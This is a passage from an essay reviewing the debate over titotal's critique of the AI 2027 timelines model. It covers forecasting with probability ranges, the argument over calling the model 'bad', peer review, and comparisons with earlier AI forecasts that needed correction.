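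Anthony DiGiovanni, another commenter, thought the underlying mistake was to insist on exact probabilities. He argued that forecasters should use a range when the evidence is so ambiguous that any single number would be arbitrary. If neither of two options is better across the whole range, he said, either is permissible. Suppose a student would attend law school only if the chance of AGI before graduation were below 20%. If the student's range is 5% to 55%, either going or not going would be reasonable. Greenblatt objected that a range containing every plausible belief would run from almost 0% to almost 100%, and thought that anyone who followed the rule would then take no action and fall back on some default. DiGiovanni replied that his rule doesn't favour doing nothing over any other choice, and denied that ranges have to be so wide, especially for ordinary personal decisions.

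### The word "bad"

titotal's title called the timeline models "bad", and this caused an argument of its own. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the substance of the critique and agreed with several of its points, but he thought the title was meant to lower AI 2027's status among people who would read no further. He also thought titotal was judging a forecast by the standards of physics, which no forecast about human society could meet.

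Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended the title of titotal's post. He said titotal had already talked to the team at length in private and had written the post for everyone else. Many people read only titles, he argued, and titotal wanted them to know that the model didn't deserve its prestige. Another commenter asked the title's critics to be consistent, since AI 2027 had used storytelling and a publicity campaign to raise the status of short timelines.

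A commenter called habryka, who had worked on the scenario, replied that it had gone through unusually intense technical review before the publicity began. That is a fair defence of the scenario, but it does little to defend the timelines model, because almost none of those reviewers seem to have read the model.

Hurried readers would have learned more from a more specific title. Someone proposed "AI 2027's Graphs Are Made Up And Unjustified", but the graphs were only a small part of the critique, so that title would have been less accurate as well as ruder. In the critique, titotal found fault with the curve, the speedup formula, the RE-Bench step and the presentation, and there may be no short, neutral phrase that covers all four.

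Cowen had argued for years that claims about AI catastrophe need formal modelling and traditional peer review, and he took the critique as vindication. Mowshowitz replied that the critique was peer review, and that it had worked. A reader of his post pointed out that journals also have reviewers comment anonymously before publication and an independent editor decide whether the authors have done enough in response.

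Public criticism found errors that the team's own reviewers had missed, but it came about eleven weeks after the launch, when most readers had already seen the forecast. Nobody could require the team to investigate the speedup formula before December. A journal might have done so, but it might also have delayed the forecast until its data were out of date.

### Were corrections of this size normal?

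The AI Futures Project thought so. One of its two examples was a forecast by Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI whom Kokotajlo respects. According to Kokotajlo, Sanders's median estimate was that running transformative AI would take 100 million to 10 billion times as much computing power as running GPT-4. Kokotajlo said in the comments that this was far too high, and the two had a pleasant discussion.

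If Kokotajlo is right, that is an enormous error. But he doesn't say that Sanders agreed with him, or how much a lower estimate would have changed the forecast. The example shows that capable forecasters can disagree enormously about an input, not that anyone corrected an error.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model is a better comparison. According to the project, correcting some of its key inputs would make its median about ten years earlier. One of those inputs appears to have been the rate of algorithmic progress. A comment under Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of the scenario quotes Scott Alexander as writing that Davidson and Cotra predicted spending and the price of computing power well but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. They assumed about 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. At 30% a year, algorithms take 26 years to become a thousand times as efficient, compared with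 a little over six at 200%.

Cotra had taken her figure mainly from one paper, which measured progress on a single image-recognition task. The AI 2027 forecasters took a similar risk by basing their doubling time largely on METR's data.

Together, the fixes to the April 2025 model moved Lifland's time-horizon median by 27 months, much less than Davidson's correction. But they nearly doubled the wait for SC, from 28 months to 55, counting from April 2025.

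The errors also differed in kind. Davidson's model apparently contained a poor estimate of something hard to measure, and later research produced a better one. The speedup bug was a programming mistake that the team could have found on the day of publication by running the model backwards. The Reinhart–Rogoff spreadsheet error is closer to the speedup bug, and JWS called that paper infamous, not normal.

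Both of the project's examples concern forecasts that, in its view, made advanced AI look too distant or too expensive, whereas the April model's errors made it look too close. The examples are good evidence that AI forecasts can be wrong by years in either direction, but two cases that the forecasters picked themselves can't show how often this happens.
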